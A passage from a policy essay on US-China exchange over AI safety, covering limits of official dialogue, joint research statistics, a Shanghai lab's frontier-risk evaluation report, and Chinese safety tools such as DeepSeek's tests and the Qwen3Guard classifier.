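Elmgren's advice to keep to non-technical subjects would limit the US-China exchange to roughly the first two levels in the table. The case for this limit is strong where trust is low. A procedure for deciding who may approve a release contains nothing that makes a model more capable, and officials can discuss it without bringing engineers who might reveal sensitive details.

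The objection is that such talks may cover too little to reduce risk. A protocol that only codifies what both sides already know reveals little, but a developer may also learn very little from it. A Chinese company could adopt a rule requiring it to test every model for cyber abilities, run the test badly, and release a dangerous model while formally complying with the rule.

How much this matters depends on what Chinese testers lack. If they lack skill, procedures won't help much, and the United States would have to consider sharing some of the fourth level. If they have the skill but their companies face no pressure to use it, an agreed rule about testing before release could help more than any technical method. There is too little public evidence to tell which is the case, but Chinese publications suggest that a lack of skill is at least not the whole problem.

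### Exchange outside government

Researchers in the two countries already work together on a scale that no official dialogue is likely to match. Bucknall and colleagues note that AI researchers often cooperate even across geopolitical rivalries. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of US-China collaborations on AI papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010. In 2021 the two countries collaborated on 2.5 times as many papers as the next most productive pair, the United Kingdom and China, but their total had grown only 2.1% since 2020.

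Those figures cover AI research in general, so they don't measure how much of the joint work concerns safety. They also count only finished papers, which don't indicate how much the co-authors shared. Two co-authors may have exchanged nothing beyond what they published, or one may have spent a year in the other's laboratory picking up tacit knowledge. US policymakers who treated the official dialogue as the main route for sharing safety methods would miss most of the exchange.

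Some evaluation methods pass from China to the United States. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a report on tests of recent Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The researchers set two thresholds for each risk, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. They found no model over a red line, but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. American officials can learn from the report much of how Chinese testers define a dangerous result.

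Chinese developers also publish safety results and tools. DeepSeek included safety tests in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 and rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The same autumn, Alibaba's Qwen team publicly released the weights of Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers that screen prompts and answers in 119 languages and dialects. One version checks each word as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

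An American laboratory could use a Chinese safety classifier such as Qwen3Guard, or copy its design, without waiting for an agreement between the two governments. It would have to check what the classifier blocks, because Qwen3Guard's list of unsafe content includes politically sensitive topics. It would also want to look for hidden weaknesses or train its own version from the published description, as a Chinese laboratory probably would with an American safeguard.
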